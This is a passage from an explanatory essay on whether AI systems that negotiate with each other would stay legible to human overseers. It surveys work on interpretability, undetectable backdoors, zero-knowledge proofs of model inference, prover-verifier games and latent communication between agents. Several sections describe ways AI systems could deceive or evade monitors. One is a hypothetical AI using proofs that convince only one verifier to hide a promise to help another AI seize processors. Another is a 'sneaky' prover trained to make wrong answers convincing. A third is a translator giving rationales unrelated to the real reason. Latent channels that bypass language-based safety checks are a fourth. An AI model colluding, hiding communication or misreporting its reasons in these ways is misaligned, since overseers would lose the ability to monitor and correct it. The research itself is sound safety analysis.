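So far, the method works only on untrained networks. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. The algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of testing on random inputs with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also estimated the probabilities of some events 100 times too rare for random testing to measure, with an error of less than 30 per cent.

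Trained networks are harder because training creates patterns that the algorithm does not track. AIcrowd, which is running a public contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls trained networks "remarkably hard". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of describing these patterns and using them in an estimate.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead the group in 2026, describes its work as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of that at "less than 50-50". He gives the group about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI takes over this kind of research.

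If he is right about both claims, AIs could understand each other in detail through explanations that no person can read. If he is right only about the first, good explanations would exist but might take too much work to find, and AIs would have a reason to use delegates.

### Behaviour that no inspection can find

These methods rely on the assumption that enough analysis of a network's weights will show what it will do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this assumption can fail. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company can plant a hidden mechanism, called a backdoor, that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. The network otherwise behaves like one without a backdoor, so the bank's tests don't detect it.

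One version of the theorem applies to any such classifier but assumes that the inspector can only run it. Another lets the inspector see all the weights and the training data, and applies to networks trained by certain methods. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved in a reasonable time, as cryptographers believe. An inspector who could detect the backdoor in a reasonable time could also solve those problems. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for one class of deep networks, in which even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell an altered network from an unaltered one.

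The theorem also limits what an honest AI can prove about itself. Suppose a practical method could certify that honestly trained networks had no such weakness. It could not certify networks with a backdoor, because they do have the weakness. The method would therefore tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. So if B came from one of these training methods, B could be honest and still have no practical way to prove it from its finished weights. The limit applies equally to A, B and the operators, however differently they think.

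Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company could prove how it trained the network by showing that it ran the agreed training method correctly and did not choose the random numbers the method uses. Producing this evidence takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also helps only if both sides can agree on a standard method, which is difficult when the customer is paying for the company's expertise. Similarly, researchers at the Alignment Research Center want to watch training and record each new pattern as it forms, because someone could scramble a finished network beyond analysis.

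The theorem does not cover today's language models as developers train them, but it gives A a good reason not to rely on inspecting B's weights. A could insist on watching B's successor being built, as in Dai's joint construction, or accept only a system designed to make its promises easy to prove. In either case, A only needs to be able to verify the system itself, so it would accept a design that no person could read.

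### Are networks built for inspection easier to read?

The best evidence on readable designs comes from sparse networks, in which nearly all the weights are zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models at OpenAI on computer code. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do one of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models of similar ability.

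One circuit with 12 parts and nine connections determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it was, and a later step copies the answer to the end.

Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. When they tested this, the full model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. People understood this network well enough to predict a failure in a new situation. None of the proofs by Gross and colleagues had led to such a prediction.

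Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights in four small models. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test the rule on new text, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and checked whether the model's predictions recovered.

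In the two sparse models, about 15 and 10 per cent of the non-zero weights had a reliable rule for when they matter, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in the two ordinary models. Sparse weights are easier to describe, but most of the non-zero ones still had no reliable short description. Such a rule also doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. If B rebuilt itself as a sparse model, its 40 per cent of the processors would do at most a hundredth of the work they do now. Reading the circuits is also slow. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits that they had chosen because they looked simple. Both problems would matter much less for a delegate, which only has to negotiate and keep one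 agreement.

There is less evidence about other readable designs. Leskelä is doubtful about modular designs, noting that human brains are probably quite modular and still hard to read. People can also write networks by hand, much like code. The Alignment Research Center did this using what it had learned from its three small trained networks, and all three replacements were more accurate than the originals. The replacement for the 432-weight network was right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained version, though it needed 22 neurons instead of 16. These tasks were simple, however, and nobody knows how to write a language model by hand.

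All these designs also came from people who wanted human-readable networks. They show that such networks are possible, but not that AIs looking for something easy to verify would choose them.

### What would settle the question

In most work so far, researchers began with an explanation that people could understand and tested whether it made proofs shorter. To settle whether a proof contains an explanation people can follow, they would have to start from the proof. Software would search for the shortest proof that gives a strong guarantee about a trained network, with no reward for making the proof readable. One group of people would study the proof, and another would get only the weights and the guarantee. Both groups would then predict the network's mistakes on new inputs.

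If the people who had the proof predicted the network much better, and this held as the networks grew, AIs that are legible to each other would probably be legible to people too. If the software found short, strong proofs that didn't help people predict the network, the case that some proofs are useful only to machines would be much stronger. If the search kept failing on larger networks, or worked only on networks designed for it, AIs would have to rely on delegates or redesign themselves.

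The 432-weight network would be a good first test case. The Alignment Research Center has challenged other researchers to estimate its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does. A method that met the challenge would explain a trained network that people have tried and failed to understand, and researchers could then test whether people understood the explanation. If his group's approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance this will become clear within six to twelve months.

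## How much does a proof have to disclose?

The view that AIs would rely on proofs only machines can check assumes that B could convince A that it will keep to 40 per cent of the processors without revealing anything else, such as the lowest share it would accept. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible in principle, and cryptographers have studied them since the 1980s. Researchers can now apply them to large language models, but so far only to prove what a model did with a particular input.

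### A Sudoku under face-down cards

Rosa wants to convince Tom that a Sudoku has a solution without helping him solve it. She secretly chooses a code that swaps the digits around, so that every 1 might become a 7 and every 2 a 4. She writes her coded solution on 81 cards, one for each square, and lays them face down. Tom then picks one of 28 sets of cards to check: any of the nine rows, nine columns or nine boxes, or the squares that were filled in at the start. Rosa turns over only those cards. In a row, column or box, Tom looks for all nine digits. In the pre-filled squares, he checks that equal digits are still equal and different digits still different.

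If the puzzle has no solution, at least one of the 28 checks must fail, whatever Rosa has written, so a false claim has at most a 27/28 chance of surviving a round. Rosa and Tom repeat the game with a new code each time, and the chance that a false claim survives 500 rounds is at most about one in 80 million. Tom learns nothing about the solution, because each round shows him only randomly coded digits that he could have made up himself.

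*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists the three properties such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one, and zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. A proof can have all three properties and still be long. Rosa's 500 rounds, for example, use far more cards than her solution has squares, so proofs about large networks need further techniques to keep them small.

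### From cards to a language model

The face-down cards act as a commitment, because they fix Rosa's digits before Tom chooses what to check. A company that wants to prove which model answered a customer replaces the cards with cryptography:

1. The company commits to the weights. It cuts them into blocks and computes a short fingerprint of each block, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one remains, which it publishes. Changing any weight would change the published fingerprint. To show later that a block belongs to the commitment, the company sends the block and the fingerprints that connect it to the top. A billion blocks need only 30 of these. Mixing secret random data into each block stops outsiders from testing guesses about its contents.
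2. It runs the model on the customer's prompt and records the intermediate results.
3. It turns the computation into equations. If a weight w times an input x gives z, the equation is wx − z = 0. For functions that don't fit simple equations, Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses published tables with 65,536 entries each.
4. It commits to the intermediate results and produces a short proof that all the equations hold.
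5. The customer checks the proof against the published fingerprint, the prompt and the reply, without needing the weights.

The fourth step works because a single random number, r, can test a huge number of equations at once. The verifier adds the left side of the first equation, r times the second, r² times the third, and so on. If every equation holds, the total is zero. If the second is off by 5 and the third by −1, the total is 5r − r², which is zero only when r is 0 or 5. With a trillion equations, fewer than a trillion values of r could make the total zero despite an error. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws r from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so an error would escape this test less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. Related techniques let the prover establish the total without sending every value, and random masks can hide the values it does send.

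Because of rounding, the same network can give slightly different results on different hardware, and one different word can change all the text after it. Most systems therefore prove claims about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of a 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token (a word or word fragment) as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A company that uses such a system has to serve customers the whole-number version, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

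### What the proofs cost

zkLLM, a system from 2024, could prove single runs of models with up to 13 billion weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, timed it on a consumer graphics card. For a 7-billion-weight model, it took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check one. The original paper gives the size of the proof as 183 kB.

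Their own scheme, published in March 2026, is much faster because it checks only a sample of the computation. The provider commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier starts from one neuron in the output, checks that its value follows from the weights and the neurons feeding into it, then moves to one of those neurons at random and repeats until it reaches the input. Committing to the values takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes about 67,000 times as long to produce a proof on the same machine. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB, and takes 12.4 milliseconds to check.

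This faster scheme gives a weaker guarantee. It should detect a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to that model's real values. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge values that would pass, and none of their attempts came close in about 3.5 million path checks. But if a provider tampers with a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, only one check in 4,096 might catch it. The scheme also isn't zero-knowledge, because the verifier sees some of the weights and neuron values.

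Proofs for larger models followed in the autumn. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) proved a few sampled blocks of a 70-billion-weight model, without hiding the weights or claiming to authenticate the whole run. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion of them, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (Yang, 2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes on one H100, a data-centre AI chip, and an ordinary home processor can check a proof in 17 seconds. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the overhead is 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model.

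Solberg's Sable, also from November, does not hide the weights and is meant for auditors and openly published models. A proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices for computing power.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a separate November project that proves things about a model's ordinary computation, within strict limits on rounding, instead of a whole-number copy. For one full reply from a model with 0.6 billion weights, proving took 450 seconds, or 570 with preparation, about 103 times as long as generating the reply. An ordinary processor checked the proof in 10.8 seconds. Song also reports a check in 10.1 milliseconds, but for a tiny test computation.

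| | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 7 billion weights | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Anchuri and colleagues, March 2026 | 7 billion weights | 5.8 ms | 3.4 MB | 12.4 ms | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion weights | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion weights | 92.5 s | About 140 MB | 19 s | No |
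| FlashProve-Next, November 2026 | 0.6 billion weights | 450 s | About 8 MB | 10.8 s | Yes |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply. FlashProve-Next also covers the whole reply but allows for errors. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering this tolerance from just under half to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

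Song chose the default to catch providers that secretly use a cheaper model, which would change most of the computation. A peer would worry about much smaller changes. If B's network decides to keep the agreement and someone changes one token from "keep" to "seize", nearly all of the computation is still correct, so A would need a proof that covers every token and would have to pay for it.

### Which network made the promise

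A full proof of this kind shows that weights matching the published commitment produce a given reply to a given prompt. If A asks B whether it will keep to 40 per cent, B can prove that the committed network answered "yes". A then knows which network made the promise, but the proof alone is no evidence about B's goals or about what the network will do with the next prompt. A valid proof does not even show that the provider used a model of the declared size, as Gong, Liu and Li found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026).

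Gietelink Oldenziel proposes that B prove its future conduct in zero knowledge. This method only hides the contents of an existing proof, so someone would first have to find an ordinary proof of B's future conduct, which nobody can yet do for a large network.

B can already prove many past decisions. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed packaging proofs of a private model's outputs on a set of test questions, so that outsiders could check its published scores. A could use the same method to test B on 1,000 randomly chosen shortages and emergencies. If B kept to the split in all of them, A could be 95 per cent confident that B would break it in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar cases. At zkLLM's speed, the 1,000 proofs would take about four and a half days.

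This evidence is useful, but the 1,000 cases would almost certainly not include a rare trigger like those in Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors. A would need separate evidence that only the committed network controls B's share of the processors.

### Proofs about training

A proof about how B was trained might be more informative, because it could rule out some ways of planting a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggested. But proving a training run takes far more computation than proving a reply, because the proof has to cover every training step, and each step involves running the network, calculating how to change each weight, and making the change. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

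Their own work, from October 2026, proves a claim about the trained model and leaves out the training run. An auditor first decides how to score the model, for example by how well it predicts text or how often it refuses harmful requests. The developer then commits to the finished weights, and the auditor chooses the test material only after that. Finally, the developer proves in zero knowledge how the model scored on that material. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer cannot train the model to pass that particular test.

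Proving the main parts of the calculation took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times don't grow with the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover the run. The auditor learns how the committed model scored, but can't tell from the proof what training data the developer used or whether the developer followed the agreed method.

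### What people can learn from a hidden proof

A person with a laptop can check a public FlashProve proof and get the same answer as a superintelligent AI would, just as with an ordinary proof checker.

But the person at the laptop learns only the statement being proved. In Song's design, a proof also covers the provider's hidden instructions and the model's hidden reasoning. A customer can verify that the visible answer came from the committed model, with its committed instructions, without seeing any of the model's reasoning.

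Overseers also should not expect to learn much from accidental leaks. Song pads every proof to a fixed size and releases it at a fixed time, because differences in size or timing could reveal something about the hidden computation. Failures can also leak information. If rounding errors prevented an honest provider from proving about one reply in a million, someone who sent a million prompts could start to learn about the model's hidden values.

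Proofs that aren't zero-knowledge leak more information, but that information is numerical. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs from Sable could be enough to expose a company's secret weights. This would be a serious loss for the company, but its own staff already have the weights and still can't explain most of what the weights do.

The proof also only needs to hide B's weights from the verifier, so other people could still inspect them. A regulator with access to the weights could study them with the best interpretability tools available and publish their fingerprint. Anyone could then check that B's replies came from the network the regulator had studied. This would prevent a deception that Anchuri and colleagues mention, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for its customers. Commitments can thus extend a careful inspection by a few people to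 millions of later uses, but someone still has to understand the network first.

### Proofs that convince only one verifier

A film of Rosa and Tom's card game would not convince anyone else, because they could have agreed in advance which cards Tom would choose. Tom is convinced only because he knows his choices were random. To make a proof public, the prover has to take the choices from something it can't control, usually a fingerprint of everything it has already committed to. Anyone can then recompute the choices and check the proof.

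A dishonest prover may change its commitment slightly and try again until the parts chosen for checking miss its mistakes. Song reports that this takes only 12.5 milliseconds against Lim and Yong's scheme, which checks very few blocks. Their scheme therefore needs random numbers from an outside source. Song's own public proofs use 315 samples to make such retrying futile. Another version uses 153 samples and has the customer or an auditor supply a random number after the provider has committed. It takes less work but gives a somewhat weaker guarantee, and a third party who wasn't there has to trust that the auditor didn't reveal the number early.

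Cryptographers can also limit a proof to one verifier on purpose. B proves to A that "either this statement is true, or I know A's secret key". A knows that B doesn't have the key, so A concludes that the statement is true. Nobody else can draw that conclusion, because A has the key and could have written the proof itself.

Suppose B used such a proof to back a promise to help A take processors from a third AI. Even if the data centre's operators intercepted the message, read the statement and ran the check successfully, they would not know whether B had promised anything. They would need other evidence, such as complete records of A's computations showing that A had not forged the proof. Operators could avoid the problem by accepting only public proofs, as long as they could stop A and B from exchanging other kinds.

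### Whether secrecy is cheap enough to become normal

The extra time needed to hide information matters more here than the total time needed for a proof. If hiding added a lot of time, AIs that made many small deals would have a reason to show each other more. The figures from November suggest that it doesn't. FlashProve hides the weights and Sable doesn't, yet by Solberg's comparison FlashProve takes about as long per weight used per token, and less time on models that use only some of their weights for each token. However, FlashProve worked on shorter texts, which makes its task easier, so a fair test would measure one system on the same task with and without hiding.

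Spot checks are the main exception, because the fastest one reveals some of the model's weights and neuron values. Anchuri and colleagues expect that hiding only the values on the sampled path would still be much cheaper than proving the whole computation. If someone builds such a scheme and it resists determined cheating, AIs would have little financial reason to disclose more than a deal requires. If hidden proofs still cost about 100 times as much as running the model, AIs might reserve them for important promises and use cheaper checks that disclose more for the rest. Song already suggests proving only about 1 per cent of replies.

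How much people learn will also depend on who chooses the statements to be proved. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. If regulators and customers demand public proofs of statements they have written, people will learn what they asked about, even if the proofs reveal little else. But being able to check any public proof on a laptop won't help people much if AI agents mostly exchange proofs of terms they drafted themselves and prefer proofs that convince only the other party.

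## When the reader is another AI, does the writing stay readable to people?

AIs can offer each other evidence that is much less formal than a proof. Language-model agents already exchange plans, worked solutions and explanations in ordinary language, which people can read too. Researchers have studied two ways this could change if the reader who matters is another AI. The text could drift until only an AI can follow it, or the AIs could stop using text and send each other their internal numbers.

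### When only the answer counts

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. As its accuracy rose, its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

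The researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments across the study. People could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the model had written them before this training. They were slower and made more mistakes with solutions from the trained model. Their performance fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where readers most need to spot errors.

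Readability didn't affect the model's reward during training, so nothing preserved it. B's explanations to A could drift in the same way if A judged them only by whether B's predictions came true.

### A game against a small verifier

To keep the writing readable, Kirchner and colleagues had the large model, the prover, write for a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover played two roles. As the "helpful" prover it had to write correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and as the "sneaky" prover it had to write wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing. Each round had two stages:

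1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It practised on an equal mix of both, from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained against that verifier. It earned a reward when a solution suited its role and scored better than its other attempts at the same problem.

The prover's new solutions then joined the verifier's practice material, and both models started the next round from their original weights.

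The goals are completeness, meaning that the verifier accepts correct solutions, and soundness, meaning that it rejects every incorrect one. Cryptographers require the same two properties of a zero-knowledge proof. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a perfect outcome of the game would have both. Their theorem assumes that a prover can learn to give any solution to any problem. No real model can do this, so the experiments aimed only for an approximation.

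With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one late example, the task is to find the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. The prover adds up the rooms correctly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore calculates the cost of four gallons instead of three, and every later step follows correctly from the mistake.

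As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as ones from before the training began, even though the prover now solved many more problems. No person took part in the prover's training, so training it to write for a small model also made its solutions easier for people to judge.

The method reduced accuracy, an effect that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the original method's accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct.

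The method also needs an answer key to establish which solutions are wrong during training. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was right. The verifiers still became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. That human test was a pilot with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order and may have improved with practice or grown tired. Still, an AI negotiating with another AI will often have no answer key, since nobody can check in advance what B will do next year.

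### Why a weak checker can stand in for a person

The most relevant result for A and B is what happened when Kirchner and colleagues changed the size of the verifier.

| Verifier's training compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, with a weak prover that wrote poor solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training, with a helpful prover that generally became more accurate |
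| Equal | An accurate prover that wrote solutions people found hard to judge |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to a question about a family's ages contained repeated promises to define "useful concepts" and ended with a dollar amount. If the reader cannot follow the subject at all, the writer has no incentive to make sense.

The equal-sized verifier, the closest thing in the study to a peer, did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict and exploit the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They also say that poorly chosen training settings could explain the result. The human data for this condition come from the same ten-person pilot, so the finding only weakly suggests that strong peers make poor substitutes for people.

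Text written to convince a weaker AI should also be easier for people to follow, because they too are weaker readers than the AI that wrote it and need many of the same steps. Suppose B writes, "My jobs pause at 40 per cent, so the split will survive a power cut." A strong reader might work out how the scheduler restarts, what it remembers and why the limit still applies. A weaker reader can't, so B has to write those steps down to convince it. A small model is a useful stand-in for a person as long as it can follow an argument but can't supply the missing steps.

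Two AIs may also learn to rely on signals unrelated to the argument. Under one of the reward schemes that Kirchner and colleagues tested, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that a very small program could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier could then recognise which prover wrote a solution without checking the mathematics. If one AI learned to trust another because of a quirk in its phrasing, a person reading the same message would see an ordinary explanation and miss what had persuaded the first AI.

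### Translating a solution after the fact

Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, with no constraint on its style. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, keeping the solver's answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator is trained to make wrong answers convincing. It receives the correct answer in advance so that it can avoid giving it.

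Kim and Lee tested the method on grade-school maths, with a solver and translator of 7 billion weights and a verifier of 1.5 billion. The solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time, and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. A prover trained by a method similar to the original one was right only 22.3 per cent of the time. They note that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which could account for part of the gap.

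The translations generally became shorter and better organised from round to round, but Kim and Lee ran no human tests, so it is unknown whether people would judge them more accurately. In a preliminary run with a verifier of only 0.5 billion weights, they saw little improvement in the writing.

A translation is "faithful" in their sense if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even if it doesn't describe how the solver got there. On test problems, 99.8 per cent of translations were faithful. For a maths problem, the missing description hardly matters, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. It matters much more if the operators ask B why it requested extra processors. B's translator could write a clear, reasonable case for the request that has nothing to do with B's actual reason. Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction between a legible solution,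 which lets a reader check whether it is right, and an explanation, which describes how the model reasoned.

Translation would still let the operators require readable text with almost no loss of accuracy. B could work in any style, then provide a checkable version of each claim. But another AI that can follow B's original has no reason to ask for a translation, so someone else would have to require it.

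### Whose reasoning helps a weaker reader

Most developers don't train their models against small verifiers, so the reasoning of existing models shows what happens when nobody is rewarding legibility. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 samples of reasoning from 12 models and found that more accurate models tend to write reasoning that is less useful to weaker ones. The weaker models mainly had 3.8 billion or about 1 billion weights.

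Longer reasoning was generally more useful to these weaker readers. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh for usefulness, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. Length doesn't explain everything, because the negative link between accuracy and usefulness was almost as strong after the researchers corrected for it. But AI systems writing for each other would likely face pressure to keep their reasoning short, since tokens cost money and take time to generate, and a peer may need only the main steps.

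The researchers also tested whether useful reasoning is easier to check. They had a larger model insert an error into correct solutions and asked small models to judge which solutions were wrong. On maths problems, a small model was less likely to misjudge correct solutions as wrong when they came from models ranked as more useful, with a correlation of 0.90. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They think this is because checking such an answer takes facts that a small model lacks and can't work out from the text. A person reading outside their own field would have the same problem, however clearly the AI writes.

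Reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, was especially hard to check when the mistakes were its own. A small model checking its maths solutions scored 0.83 when the errors had been inserted and 0.47 when they were GPT-OSS-120B's own, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. For Kimi-K2-Thinking's solutions, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. The comparison between models isn't perfectly fair, because different models fail on problems of different difficulty.

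One result counts against a sharp divide between weak and strong readers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of the problems with several stronger readers, including some that reason before answering. The stronger readers' rankings correlated with the weaker reader's at 0.74 to 0.93, and reasoning that helped one reader mostly helped the others. However, none of the 12 models had been trained to satisfy any of these readers, and in the OpenAI experiments that kind of training changed how the prover wrote.

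### Passing hidden states instead of words

All of this assumes that AIs keep writing to each other. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it uses to score every token in its vocabulary. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a token carries about 15 bits of information and a hidden state about 40,000. In latent communication, one model sends another its internal states directly instead of reducing them to words.

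The best-known system is LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. It needs no extra training. A typical team has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, and works like this:

1. The planner reads the problem and its instructions. As it reads, each of its layers stores numbers about every token, which serve as its working memory. Engineers call this memory a key-value cache.
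2. The planner computes a hidden state but doesn't choose a token. The system adjusts the state to resemble an ordinary input and feeds it back in. The planner usually takes 40 to 80 such steps.
3. The system copies the planner's whole cache, layer by layer, and places it in front of the critic's own.
4. The critic carries on as if it had read and thought everything that the planner had. The refiner and solver follow in turn, and only the solver writes any text.

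Zou and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions in maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming. LatentMAS beat single models by an average of 14.6 per cent, but most of that came from working as a team. Compared with an identical team whose members wrote to each other in text, the average gain was 2.8 per cent, or 4.6 per cent for a team of specialists reporting to a summariser. Teams using text sometimes did better, as on grade-school maths, where the smallest team scored 89.8 per cent with text and 88.2 per cent without it. The efficiency gains were larger and more consistent, with the latent teams running about four times as fast and producing 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens.

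Du and colleagues trained their models to communicate, so the sender and receiver don't have to be copies of each other. One model plans a household task in a simulated home and sends the hidden states behind its plan. A second model, which has learned to interpret them, carries out the task. With 7-billion-weight models, the second model completed 70.5 per cent of tasks of a familiar kind, compared with 64.3 per cent when it received the plan as text and 62.1 per cent when it received no message. A receiver from a different model family, Llama, did just as well with hidden states from the same sender.

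The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On unfamiliar household tasks, the latent message beat the written plan by three percentage points. On competition maths, it beat a written message overall, but its score of 36.9 per cent was below the 38.4 per cent of a single model trained on written reasoning. It beat that model only on the hardest problems, by 15.8 per cent to 15.1.

Du and colleagues also report producing messages up to 24 times faster, in 0.39 seconds instead of 9.19. This compares a latent message of eight states with their own full-length latent message, not with text. When a model was trained to write such short messages, the receiver still succeeded on 66.4 per cent of familiar tasks.

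### How much of the gain comes from the message

A team may score higher with latent messages without communicating anything. Similarly, a student who does better after being given a page of notes may have found the answer in them, or may just work more carefully with notes on the desk. A teacher could find out which by giving the student notes on a different question.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this with LatentMAS. They compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the right message, and with a message that the sender had produced for a different problem. The figures are in percentage points:

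| Questions | Model | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about another problem | Extra effect of the right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 4 billion weights | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition maths | 8 billion weights | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| Grade-school maths | 4 billion weights | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Grade-school maths | 8 billion weights | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

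On competition maths, more than half of the smaller model's improvement and most of the larger model's did not depend on the message being about the right problem. The samples had only 40 to 100 problems each, so the 6.7-point effect, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 12.5 points.

A larger study the following month, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), tested two situations separately. In the first, the receiver got ordinary test questions that it could answer alone. On grade-school maths, a receiver with 8 billion weights was right 93.7 per cent of the time whether it got the correct message or one about another problem. In all seven tests with Qwen3 models, any difference between correct and wrong messages was smaller than the 2.8 per cent gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. On medical questions, blanking out the message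 lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the wrong one made no detectable difference.

The sender then saw four made-up pairs of random letter strings that the receiver could not know, and the receiver had to say which string went with a given partner. With the right message, the same receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a message that lacked the relevant facts, it got 23 to 25 per cent, about the same as guessing among four options. When it received the wrong sender's message, it usually gave the answer that fitted that message, which shows that it was using the contents.

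The result varied by system when Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on two other latent channels. KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, gained about nine points from the right message. C2C, which converts one model's cache for use by a different model, showed no detectable transfer of the private facts.

A negotiation between A and B resembles the test with private facts, because A needs to learn things that only B knows. A latent channel could therefore carry real content between them, but it would have little advantage over text if B only had to state a few facts. When Cheng and colleagues pasted the letter pairs into the receiver's prompt as text, the receiver also got every question right. They did this to check that the task was solvable, not to compare text with latent messages, but four short facts clearly fit into a sentence or two. For now, AIs have little reason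 to abandon text for the sake of accuracy, though they have a stronger reason to do so for speed.

### Can people read a latent message?

Du and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot read their messages directly, which makes monitoring harder, and that such a channel might be used to get around safety measures that depend on language. Cheng and colleagues also list the lack of a readable transcript among the drawbacks.

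People may still be able to interpret the messages. Zou and colleagues built a "debug mode" that turns each model's latent steps into text. They also compared the latent steps with the words that a text-based team wrote for 300 medical questions, and found that both occupied nearly the same region of the model's internal space. This suggests that the steps and the words have related meanings, but two messages in the same region can still differ on an important detail, such as whether B agreed to 40 per cent or 50.

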